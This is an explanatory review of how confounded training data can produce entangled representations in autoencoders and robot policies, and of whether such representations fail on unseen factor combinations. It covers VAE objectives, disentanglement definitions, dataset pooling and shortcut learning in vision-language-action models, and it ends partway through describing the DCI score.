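# Entangled Representations from Confounded Training Data and Generalisation to Unseen Factor Combinations

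## Factors, codes and unseen combinations

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input such as an image. A representation is entangled when one of those numbers changes with two or more properties of the input, such as an object's colour and shape. A common hypothesis is that if two properties nearly always occur together in the training data, the network learns a representation that mixes them and then fails on inputs that pair them in a new way. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and body height. The two are correlated in any collection of photographs of people, though it is easy to imagine a tall person with small feet. A network trained only on the photographs may represent both properties with a single number for "size".

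### A grid of two colours and two shapes

Suppose each picture in a training set shows one object, either red or blue and either a circle or a square. Four combinations are possible, but the training set contains only two.

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | in training | never in training |
| Blue | never in training | in training |

A model trained on this set and then given a red square should draw a red square if its task is to redraw the picture, or answer "square" if its task is to name the shape. The training pictures do not guarantee either result. For example, a classifier that has learned to answer A for red circles and B for blue squares could be using colour or shape, since both rules classify every training picture correctly. On the red square, the colour rule gives A and the shape rule gives B. More red circles and blue squares would not determine which rule the classifier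 learns, so that depends on something outside the data, such as the network's architecture or the training objective.

People seem to manage this easily. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, give almost the same example, in which someone who has only seen blue squares and red circles can still recognise a red square. This ability is called combinatorial generalisation, and it applies to producing pictures as well as recognising them. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, expect a model that can draw red triangles and blue squares to also be able to draw blue triangles and red squares.

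Colour and shape are factors of variation, which are properties that can differ between examples. The red square is an unseen combination, because red and square both appear in training but never together. A green triangle would pose a different problem, because the training set contains no triangles and nothing green.

### Encoder, decoder and latent code

Many experiments on this question use an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short vector of numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Each entry of the code is called a latent dimension. The code is usually far smaller than the image. For example, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016) used a code of ten numbers for images of 4,096 pixels. Other models, such as classifiers, can take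 the code as input instead of the pixels.

A decoder can perfectly redraw the grid's two training pictures, the red circle and the blue square, from either of two codes. The first code has one dimension for colour (−1 for red, +1 for blue) and another for shape (−1 for circle, +1 for square), so the red circle is at (−1, −1) and the blue square is at (+1, +1). The second has a single dimension, with the red circle at −1 and the blue square at +1.

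The two-dimensional code has an obvious place for the red square, (−1, +1), although the decoder was not trained on that point. The one-dimensional code has no place for it, because moving along its only dimension changes colour and shape together. The one-dimensional code is therefore called entangled, while the two-dimensional code, in which colour and shape can change separately, is called disentangled.

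### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which became the standard model in this literature. Its encoder does not assign an image a single point. For each latent dimension it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a small cloud of possible codes. Training draws a random point z from the cloud and passes it to the decoder. It then adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the training images x:

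E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the cloud for image x, and p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder gives the original image when starting from z. The designer chooses the prior p(z), a distribution over codes, before training. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the training data.

The first part, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder returns something close to the original image. On its own, it would favour tiny clouds far apart, so that the decoder could never confuse two images.

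The second part, the KL term, works against this. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when the two coincide. For a single Gaussian dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A dimension that doesn't depend on the image, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, adds nothing to the KL term. A dimension that puts red circles at −1 and blue squares at +1, with σ = 0.1, adds about 2.3 nats per image (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Training therefore uses a dimension only if doing so improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the KL term.

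The usual prior is a standard Gaussian, N(0, I). Its dimensions are independent, so the value of one gives no information about any other. It has no trainable parameters, so it stays the same even if colour and shape always go together in the training set. Träuble and colleagues point out that the objective constrains the code's structure only by favouring closeness to this prior. The objective does not require one dimension to represent colour and another to represent shape.

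Several later methods encourage independent dimensions more strongly. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a number β greater than 1, where β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explained the effect of β by splitting the average KL term into two parts: the mutual information between image and code, and KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), the distance from the prior to the distribution q(z) of codes over the whole training set. Penalising the second part pushes the dimensions towards independence. A large β also penalises the first, so the code loses information about the image and the reconstructions get worse. Their method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary objective and subtracts a separate penalty on the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j)), which is zero exactly when the dimensions are independent across the training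 set. To estimate this penalty, another network learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, in which each entry comes from a different image. β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE, which also appear often in the experiments, penalise dependence between dimensions too.

### Why one dimension per factor looked promising

Learning each factor separately is appealing partly because there are far fewer factor values than combinations of them. The images in dSprites, a standard test set, come in 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones, which makes 737,280 combinations but only 113 factor values. A model that learned each factor separately could in principle cover all the combinations after training on a small share of them.

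In their 2017 paper, Higgins and colleagues argued from the example of apples whose shape, colour and size are set independently. A process that can produce a small green apple this way can also produce a small red one or a big green one. If a code keeps those factors in separate dimensions, a simple classifier can rely on the shape dimension alone, so its answers will not change when colour or size does. *Lost in Latent Space* reports that researchers hoped disentangled codes would either capture the compositional structure of the data or recover the causal variables behind it.

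In the 2016 study, Higgins and colleagues trained VAEs on about 55% of the dSprites-style combinations. The training set included every shape and every size, but some combinations were missing, such as small squares at any rotation or position. A linear classifier then had to identify which factor had changed between two images with held-out combinations, given their codes. It did well with the disentangled codes of a model with β = 4, and significantly worse with the entangled codes of a model with β = 0. This comparison does not isolate the effect of entanglement, because setting β to 0 removes the KL term altogether, which also changes the code in other ways. The score also measures disentanglement on new combinations, so it does not show whether the decoder could draw them.

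Another experiment in the same study, closer to the grid example, used training images of an amoeba-like object with four arms whose lengths varied in linked pairs. A long third arm, for instance, never appeared with a short fourth arm. The VAE represented each pair of arms with one main latent dimension rather than one for each arm. Higgins and colleagues counted this as a success because the code had captured the statistical regularities of the data. But the code has the same limitation as the one-dimensional code in the grid example if the goal is to generate a picture of a long third arm beside a short fourth one. Whether the code is a success therefore depends on its intended use, which the training images don't specify.

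Ten years later, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as unclear. Researchers now also study the question in larger models. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) examines what form the codes of image-recognition systems must take for those systems to identify factors that never occurred together in training.

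### The test sets

To test any of this, experimenters need images whose factors they know. Five datasets recur:

- dSprites: 737,280 small black-and-white images of a heart, an ellipse or a square, which vary in shape, size, rotation and position.
- Shapes3D: 480,000 computer-rendered images of a coloured object against a floor and a wall, with six factors (three colours, plus the object's shape, size and orientation).
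- MPI3D: 1,036,800 images, in each of several versions, of an object on the tip of a robot arm, with seven factors that include the arm's two joint angles.
- Colored MNIST: handwritten digits in red or green, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time.
- CelebA: 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes, according to MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*.

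dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D contain every combination of their factor values. For MPI3D this took some engineering. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes a closed platform with three cameras, a rotating table for the background colour, and an arm that moved each of its two joints through 40 positions. Because nothing is missing, the factors in these sets are independent until an experimenter removes some images or samples them unevenly. Montero and colleagues, in their 2021 study, recreated the empty cell of the grid by removing every dSprites image with a square in the right half.

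This gives exact control but makes the data less realistic. A set of photographs built this way would need as many tall people with small feet as short people with small feet. Kim and Mnih concede that their definition of disentanglement, which does not allow for correlated factors, suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) lists among its limitations that it assumes the target factors in advance, as most earlier methods do, whereas the factors in real data may be unknown.

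Colored MNIST tests a correlation shift, in which both colours occur with both labels in the training images and only the proportions change at test. In the version from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), digits 0 to 4 carry one label and 5 to 9 the other, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training group and 90% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images. A rule that used colour alone would thus score about 85% in training and 10% at test, while a perfect rule for the digits would score 75% on both. Ordinary training produced a network with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, so the network relied mainly on colour. The digits were still learnable, since a network given the images in greyscale reached 73.0% at test. Failure on this test does not by itself show what a model would do with a combination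 it had never seen.

CelebA's correlations, by contrast, come from real photographs, but researchers can't set its factors one at a time. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) gives the example of gender and hair style, where changing one often requires changing the other to keep the photograph realistic.

### The claim in three premises

The hypothesis that confounded data cause failures on new combinations, by way of entangled codes, rests on three premises:

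1. The training data confound the factors. Properties that could vary independently, such as colour and shape, depend on each other in the training set, and some of their combinations may be missing.
2. Training on such data rewards a code that mixes the factors.
3. A mixed code fails on combinations outside the data, and it fails because of the mixing.

Each premise could be false while the other two are true. A network might encode colour and shape separately even though they never vary independently in the training data, or it might fail on the red square for a reason unrelated to its code. Each premise therefore needs its own test, and the following sections discuss the premises in order.

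## How training data become confounded

Training data can be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) and still be confounded. Suppose someone builds the grid's training set by flipping a fair coin for each picture, drawing a red circle on heads and a blue square on tails. The pictures are i.i.d. because the flips are independent and every picture comes from the same distribution. But colour always predicts shape, because each flip determines both.

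### Three assumptions behind "i.i.d."

In machine learning, "i.i.d." often stands for more than the statistical term does. It can cover three assumptions:

- The examples are independent of one another.
- The examples in training and in later use come from the same distribution.
- The factors within a single example are independent.

The coin-flip set satisfies the assumption about examples. If later pictures come from the same coin, it also satisfies the assumption about training and use, and a classifier that uses only colour never makes a mistake. The set violates the assumption about factors. Half of the pictures are red and half show circles, so if colour and shape were independent, a quarter of the pictures would be red circles, but half actually are.

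Two different things can therefore go wrong. A classifier that relies on colour fails once red squares turn up, because training and use no longer match. A disentanglement method can run into trouble with no change of distribution at all. Träuble and colleagues write the assumption behind most such methods as

p(c₁, …, cₙ) = p(c₁) × … × p(cₙ),

where c₁ to cₙ are the factors that generated an image. For the coin-flip set, this equation is false before training even begins. The reverse can also happen. A model that trains on all four combinations in equal numbers, and then meets only red squares, faces a change of distribution although its training set was not confounded.

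### Where the dependence comes from

Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two or more variables. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *C-Disentanglement*, give the example of heat strokes and ice cream. Hot weather brings more of both, so they are correlated, but the correlation may disappear among days with the same temperature. Their image example is a set of fruit photographs, in which the type of fruit influences colour, shape and size.

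Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that half of the fruits are apples and half are pears. Of the apples, 80% are red and 90% are round, while of the pears, 20% are red and 10% are round. The remaining fruits are green, and within each type colour and shape are independent. In the whole set, 74% of the red fruits are round, but only 26% of the green ones are. Painting a green fruit red would not make it any rounder, however. To calculate the effect of such an intervention, one averages over the types of fruit in their overall proportions, not in the proportions found among red fruits:

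P(round | do(red)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The "do" marks an intervention that sets the colour from outside. Painting the fruits green also gives 0.5, so colour has no effect on shape. Liu and colleagues call such factors causally independent and point out that neither causal nor statistical independence implies the other.

Selection can create dependence without a common cause. Suppose all four combinations of the grid are equally common in the world, but a collector discards every blue circle. Half of the red pictures then show circles, but none of the blue ones do. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) counts selection bias among the unobserved confounders, but selection bias needs a different correction from a common cause. Holding a common cause fixed removes the dependence it created. Dependence from selection exists only among the pictures the collector kept, so correcting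 it requires either the discarded pictures or knowledge of how the collector chose.

Merging data sets can also make factors dependent, even if they were independent in each set. The data set an example comes from then plays the same role as the type of fruit.

Unlike confounding, direct causation produces a real dependence between factors. If a lamp moves to the left of an object, the shadow moves to the right. A model that predicts the shadow's position from the lamp's will also be correct in new scenes, and a representation that let the two vary independently would describe scenes that cannot exist.

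Foot length and body height are harder to classify. Longer feet do not make a person taller, and Träuble and colleagues name age and sex as possible common causes. But holding age and sex fixed would probably not remove the correlation, because genes and nutrition affect growth throughout the body. Nobody can lengthen a person's feet to see what happens. The claim that the two "could vary independently" therefore rests partly on people being able to imagine it.

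Whether a model should keep the correlation depends on its purpose, as with the linked arms of the amoeba-like object. An investigator estimating someone's height from a footprint needs the correlation, but Träuble and colleagues give reasons for separating the two factors. A model trained on people of one sex and age bracket may later have to work for others, and a decision that should be fair with respect to sex should not depend on sex through a correlated factor.

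### Uniform, non-uniform and partial support

The source of a dependence does not determine how severe it is. Gaudi and colleagues, who study image generators trained on coloured digits, distinguish three cases. Support is uniform if all combinations are equally likely, non-uniform if all occur but some are more likely than others, and partial if some never occur. The table applies these terms to the grid. Its last column gives the mutual information between colour and shape, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other and is zero only if they are independent.

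| Support | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 bits |
| Non-uniform | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.53 bits |
| Partial, one combination missing | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% | 0.25 bits |
| Partial, two combinations missing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 bit |

The dependence between colour and shape can be weak even when a combination is missing. The collector who threw away the blue circles left 0.25 bits of mutual information, less than the non-uniform set has with all four combinations present. Colour and shape can also be independent when the four combinations have unequal probabilities. If 90% of the pictures are red and 90% of the pictures of each colour show circles, colour and shape are independent, even though 81% of the pictures are red circles and 1% are blue squares.

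The distinction matters in practice because training can give more weight to red squares when they are rare, but not when the data contain none, as under partial support. With non-uniform support, a change in the frequency of red squares is only a correlation shift, as in Colored MNIST. Partial support is hard to avoid when factors have many values, and many pairs of words appear rarely or never even in web-scale image collections.

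Gaudi and colleagues place two conditions on partial support. Each factor value must occur in training, which excludes the green triangle. Each training combination must also differ from at least one other in exactly one factor. The grid's original training set fails this second condition because a red circle and a blue square differ in both colour and shape. Adding blue circles would satisfy it, even though red squares would still be missing.

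### What happens when two data sets are pooled

Large training sets are often made by merging many smaller ones. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied this merging in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. Its component data sets come from different robots and environments, and most contain fewer than ten tasks. Only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks appear in more than one data set.

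Suppose two data sets contribute equally to a pool. Let u be a factor that matters for the task, such as the instruction, and v a factor that does not, such as the camera viewpoint. Within each set, u and v are independent, but the sets share no values of u or v. The derivation uses entropy (H), the average number of bits needed to specify a value. For k equally likely values, it is log₂ k.

1. Specifying u takes one bit for the data set, plus the average entropy within a set. Therefore H(u) = 1 + ½[H(u₁) + H(u₂)], where u₁ and u₂ are the factor within each set. The same holds for v.
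2. Knowing v reveals which set the example came from, since the sets share no viewpoints. It reveals nothing more about u, because the factors are independent within each set. The mutual information I(u; v) is therefore exactly 1 bit.
3. Xing and colleagues normalise this value as 2I(u; v) / [H(u) + H(v)]. If C is the sum of the four within-set entropies, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the result is 2 / (2 + C/2), or 4 / (C + 4).

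| Contents of each set (equally likely values) | C | Mutual information | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 instruction, 1 viewpoint | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 |
| 2 instructions, 2 viewpoints | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 8 instructions, 8 viewpoints | 12 bits | 1 bit | 0.25 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that a lack of diversity within data sets strengthens spurious correlations. This is true of the normalised measure, because more diversity makes the link between viewpoint and instruction a smaller share of the total variation. But the mutual information stays at one bit. Even with eight viewpoints in each set, a single viewpoint is enough to identify the set and rule out half of the sixteen instructions, so removing the link requires overlap between the sets.

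For overlapping sets, Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound on the normalised measure, which falls to zero when every value occurs in both sets. Their proof tacitly assumes that shared values are equally likely in the two sets. Without that assumption, the exact departure from independence for two sets of equal weight is

p(u, v) − p(u)p(v) = ¼ [p₁(u) − p₂(u)] [p₁(v) − p₂(v)].

This is zero for all values only if at least one factor has the same distribution in both sets. Suppose both sets contain viewpoints A and B and instructions C and D. In one set, 90% of the examples use viewpoint A and 90% use instruction C, while in the other both shares are 10%. The overlap is complete and the bound is zero, but the viewpoint still gives 0.32 bits of information about the instruction. Matching one factor is enough. If both laboratories film from the same mix of viewpoints, viewpoint and instruction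 are independent in the pool, even if the laboratories share no instructions.

The same problem occurs in medicine. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained models on combinations of four chest X-ray data sets, with nine labels. In 43% of the settings, adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the patient group on which the model did worst. Compton and colleagues attribute this to image artefacts that differ between hospitals. When a disease is more common at one hospital, that hospital's artefacts become predictive of the disease. According to the formula, equal disease rates across hospitals would remove the dependence, but balancing the data only sometimes improved performance.

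### Robot policies that follow the viewpoint

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Most of the policies in these experiments are vision-language-action models, which build on a network pretrained on images and text. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. When the instruction was to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The two tasks came from different data sets within Open X-Embodiment.

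To test the cause directly, the researchers fine-tuned a policy called π0 on a physical robot arm with two cameras. They gave it 20 demonstrations from viewpoint A with the instruction to put a tissue bag on a plate, and 20 from viewpoint B with the instruction to do the same with a snack bag. Both bags were on the table every time. This is the case C = 0 in the table above, where the viewpoint alone determines the task. When the researchers then told the robot to move the snack bag from viewpoint A, it put the tissue bag on the plate.

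The success rate across the swapped pairings was 0.2, with ten trials per condition. Human raters also scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly attempted the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 otherwise. The average score, called the shortcut degree, was 0.6.

Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, reduced the shortcut degree to 0 and raised success to 0.75, even though the swapped pairings were still missing from the training set. If a fraction f of all demonstrations show the third object, split evenly between the viewpoints, the viewpoint still carries 1 − f bits about the instruction. The policy therefore stopped following the viewpoint when the dependence between viewpoint and instruction had only weakened. The third object also connects the two data sets in the way that Gaudi and colleagues require, since each training combination now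 has a neighbour that differs in one factor.

Another remedy was to generate synthetic images of each demonstration from the other viewpoint, which supplies the missing pairings directly. It gave a shortcut degree of 0.15 and a success rate of 0.55. With so few trials, these results are weak evidence that either remedy is better.

Xing and colleagues also varied the training data systematically in LIBERO, a simulated environment with a robot arm. In all ten tasks, the robot had to put a bowl on a red plate, and only the bowl's starting position and the matching instruction differed. The scene contained only one bowl, so a policy could have succeeded by locating it in the image. The training data had 200 demonstrations per task and consisted of two sets, each with its own bowl positions and range of viewpoints. The tests showed each set's bowl positions from the other set's viewpoints.

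The researchers trained MiniVLA and the vision-only Diffusion Policy from scratch, and fine-tuned π0. All three initially relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded, but they sometimes succeeded when each set covered a wider range of viewpoints or the two ranges were closer together. The policies stopped using the shortcut before they learned to do the task. Adding more bowl positions to each set helped MiniVLA and π0 but not Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions.

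More variety can also do harm. In one experiment, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, one for each task, reduced MiniVLA's success on the swapped tests to zero. With ten equally common tasks, the viewpoint provides one bit of information about the task when there are two viewpoints, and 3.3 bits, enough to identify the task, when each task has its own.

### What work in 2026 added

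A policy can appear competent while ignoring its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that never received instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image was usually enough to identify the task.

*APT* (2026) puts a limit on how much such a policy loses. Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. If the image nearly determines the instruction, so that H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε, then

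0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ ε.

The first entropy is the lowest average loss that a policy can reach without the instruction, and the second is the lowest it can reach with it. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the lowest achievable training loss by at most ε. In the experiment with the two bags, ε was zero, so using the instruction could not lower this loss. *APT* also argues that training favours the policy that ignores instructions because it is simpler, but the inequality does not prove this.

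Words can also become shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies whose training data paired the word "red" with a downward movement. When the red object was moved to the top, the word could still trigger the downward movement.

However, policies can respond differently to the same dependence in the training data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the viewpoint test with more policies on two LIBERO tasks. With the viewpoints far apart, π0, its successor π0.5 and MiniVLA attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% to 100% of swapped trials. SmolVLA, a smaller policy trained on the same data, never did. It completed only 10% of the swapped trials, so most of its failures had some other cause. Replacing its pretrained vision-language network with an older version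 raised the rate at which it followed the viewpoint from 0% to 45%. SmolVLA did follow other cues on a physical robot. When both the colour of a cup and the background matched the task in training, it followed them in 27.5% of swapped trials.

Gerigk and colleagues then added a classifier to predict the task from the image features, and trained the policy's visual part to make this prediction difficult. The shortcut rate of π0 fell from 99% to 0%, and its success on swapped trials rose from 0% to 48%. A simple classifier trained afterwards could still predict the task from the image features, so the policy had stopped relying on information that its features still contained. The presence of a confounded factor in a representation therefore does not by itself cause the failure.

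In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared adding data with changing the representation. The training data showed five LIBERO tasks only from viewpoints between 10° and 25°, and the other five only from viewpoints between 55° and 70°. The basic policy never succeeded when the viewpoints were swapped, and its shortcut degree was 73%. Pretraining on other robot data with altered viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting raised success to only 2% and lowered the shortcut degree to 69%. With a method that trains separate codes for the task and the visual conditions, the same data raised success to 58% and lowered the shortcut degree to 5%.

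This result is consistent with the one with synthetic viewpoints because Xing and colleagues added the missing views to the confounded demonstrations, whereas here the extra variety was in other data sets and the LIBERO demonstrations remained as confounded as before. On a physical robot, the method of Kim and colleagues increased success on swapped pairings from 29.7% to 80.2%.

Two other studies confounded parts of the instruction with each other. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) used cubes and plates in four colours, which gives sixteen combinations. The demonstrations covered only the four in which the cube and plate had the same colour. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, three policies succeeded in 99% to 100% of trials with those four combinations, but in 1% to 8% with the other twelve. On a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials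 with familiar combinations and 9 of 60 with new ones.

In one recorded failure, a robot instructed to put the blue cube on the green plate picked up the correct cube but put it on the blue plate. In training, the blue cube had always gone on the blue plate, so seeing it in the gripper was enough to predict the plate. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem without demonstrating any new combinations. They paired existing images with new instructions and used demonstrations of the individual steps to train the policy's response. On the physical robot, success on new combinations rose to 43 of 60.

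*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the difference between training and use into three parts. Individual instruction values may become more or less common, familiar values may occur in new combinations, and the same full instruction may lead to different situations and actions. When each part is measured as a distance, the average loss can change by at most the sum of the three distances multiplied by the largest possible loss.

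If all four combinations in the grid are equally common in use, the first distance is zero, since red and blue are equally common in training and in use. The second distance is |1 − ½| + |0 − ½| = 1 for red objects, because all of them are circles in training but only half are in use. Blue objects give the same value. A model can fail when the distance is large, but it does not always do so.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a robot had to pick up one of four objects, put it into one of four containers and press one of four buttons. A policy trained on four of the 64 combinations, which together included every object, container and button, succeeded in 0.4% of trials with the others. Fine-tuning it on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised its success rate to 54.7%. The policy had by then seen every combination, but training from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations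 worked considerably less well. Wang and colleagues infer that the policy had already learned the individual skills and mainly lacked the ability to select them from a new instruction. A policy trained on 16 tasks that included every pair of values once succeeded in 78.2% of trials with unseen combinations, nearly matching the 78.6% overall success rate of a policy trained on all 64.

In another of their tasks, parts of the instruction did depend on each other. The robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named a container only for the second, so the correct choice for the first depended on a later part of the instruction. A policy that saw only the part for the current step could not learn this rule from any amount of data, and it put both objects into the same container more often than a policy that received the whole instruction.

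## What an entangled code is

The second premise, that confounded data reward a mixed code, depends on what "mixed" means. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) write that disentanglement is most commonly defined as a one-to-one correspondence between factors and latent dimensions. They point out that standard methods conflate this correspondence with statistical independence between the dimensions. A code that keeps all the information about the factors can have both properties if the factors are independent, but not if they are correlated.

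### Two codes for foot length and height

An image depends on its factors and the code depends on the image, so each latent dimension zᵢ is a function of the factors s₁, …, sₙ. The Jacobian of the code with respect to the factors is the table of derivatives ∂zᵢ/∂sⱼ, which measure how zᵢ changes when sⱼ changes slightly and the other factors stay fixed. Träuble and colleagues define a code as disentangled if this table is diagonal after reordering, so that each dimension depends on exactly one factor. In an entangled code, at least one dimension depends on two or more factors.

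The Jacobian describes the encoder alone. Whether two dimensions are statistically dependent also depends on how often each combination of factors occurs. Suppose that foot length s₁ and body height s₂, each rescaled to a standard normal distribution, are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. One possible code is simply (s₁, s₂). It is disentangled, but its dimensions share

−½ ln(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51 nats

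of mutual information, because the factors do. Another possible code consists of the rescaled sum and difference:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√3.6, v = (s₁ − s₂)/√0.4

The sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 and the difference has a variance of 0.4, so u and v both have a variance of 1. Their covariance is proportional to Var(s₁) − Var(s₂), which is zero, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. But when either factor increases by 1, u increases by 0.53 and v changes by 1.58, up for one factor and down for the other. Every entry of the Jacobian is therefore non-zero, so the code is entangled even though its dimensions have no mutual information.

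Rescaling the dimensions of the first code would not make them independent, because mutual information stays the same when each variable is transformed separately and reversibly. A method that requires independent dimensions therefore rules out every disentangled code for these two factors. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* for codes that reserve a block of dimensions for each factor. If the first block determined foot length and the second determined height, the blocks would share at least as much information as foot length and height do. Forcing the blocks to be independent therefore removes information about at least one factor from its block.

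### Reading out a factor that has no place of its own

Although neither u nor v represents foot length or height alone, a linear readout recovers both exactly:

s₁ = 0.95u + 0.32v, s₂ = 0.95u − 0.32v

These equations hold for every combination of foot length and height, however rare, as long as the encoder still computes u and v correctly. A code can therefore be entangled without losing information.

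A successful readout also doesn't prove that the code responds to a factor. If a code contains only foot length, a regression can still explain 64% of the variance in height, because foot length and height are correlated. The table compares four codes under the training distribution.

| Code | Mutual information between dimensions | Factors that affect each dimension | Variance recovered by a linear readout (foot length, height) |
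|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 0.51 nats | one | 100%, 100% |
| u and v | 0 | two | 100%, 100% |
| u only | does not apply | two | 90%, 90% |
| s₁ only | does not apply | one | 100%, 64% |

The code with only u is the single "size" number from the beginning of the report. It looks adequate on the training data, where the discarded difference accounts for only 10% of the variance. The best estimate of each factor from u is the average of the two factors. If foot length and height were uncorrelated, this estimate would recover only 50% of the variance, and with a correlation of −0.8 it would recover 10%. A tall person with small feet, a short person with large feet and someone average in both respects can all have u = 0, so no decoder or classifier given only u can tell them apart.

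With u and v, by contrast, the mixing matters for some uses of the code and not others. A linear classifier that reads both dimensions loses nothing, but someone who raises u by 1 increases both foot length and height by 0.95. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that needs an object's shape and position to grasp it, but needs the objects' colours and positions to point at all the red ones. The robot could select the relevant dimensions for each task only if the code kept these factors separate.

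The code with only s₁ is not entangled, because its one dimension responds to a single factor, but it is not fully disentangled either, because no dimension represents height. A factor can also need more than one dimension. An angle, for example, runs in a circle, so a code may represent it by its sine and cosine. Both dimensions respond only to the angle, so the code is not entangled, even though factors and dimensions no longer correspond one-to-one.

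### The causal definition

Derivatives make sense for foot length but not for shape, which cannot change by a small amount. The causal definition uses interventions instead. Suter and colleagues require that no factor affects another, although the factors may be correlated, like the colour and shape of the fruit in the earlier example. A code is disentangled if, when an experimenter fixes the factor that a dimension represents, changing the other factors does not change the dimension's expected value.

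A test based on observation alone would wrongly suggest that the first dimension of the code (s₁, s₂) is entangled. Among people whose height is one standard deviation above the mean, the average foot length is 0.8, so this dimension changes with height in the observed data. If an experimenter could change height and leave foot length alone, this dimension would stay the same, but u and v would both change. For a smooth code without randomness, the Jacobian gives the exact effect of slightly changing one factor by intervention, so the two definitions agree.

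*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) requires that, for each dimension, there is some factor that, once fixed, keeps the dimension from changing when any of the other factors change. The code with only foot length satisfies this condition, so the condition excludes mixing but does not guarantee that the code represents every factor.

Testing the causal definition can be difficult. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, note that establishing whether features affect one another is generally impossible without substantial knowledge of the causal structure. Missing combinations cause a further problem. Suter and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention by averaging over the other factors in their overall proportions. In the original grid, the expected code after setting an object's colour to red would be

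½ E(z | red circle) + ½ E(z | red square),

but the training set contains no red squares from which to estimate the second term. Someone has to produce such a picture and give it to the encoder.

For some sets of factors, the definition does not apply. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Changing the temperature changes the resistance, and voltage is the product of current and resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code for only temperature and current omits two factors but loses no information, and whether it is complete depends on which description of the circuit someone wants.

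### Scores for whole codes and for single pairs

The most common score in the experiments on correlated factors is DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, compute it as follows:

1. Train a regression model to predict each of the K factors from the code, and record the importance Rᵢⱼ of dimension i for factor j. For a linear model, this is the absolute value of the weight.
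2. Divide each dimension's importances by their sum, which gives shares Pᵢⱼ. The disentanglement of dimension i is 1 plus the sum over j of Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ. This is 1 if the dimension matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all.
3. Average over the dimensions, giving more weight to those with greater total importance.

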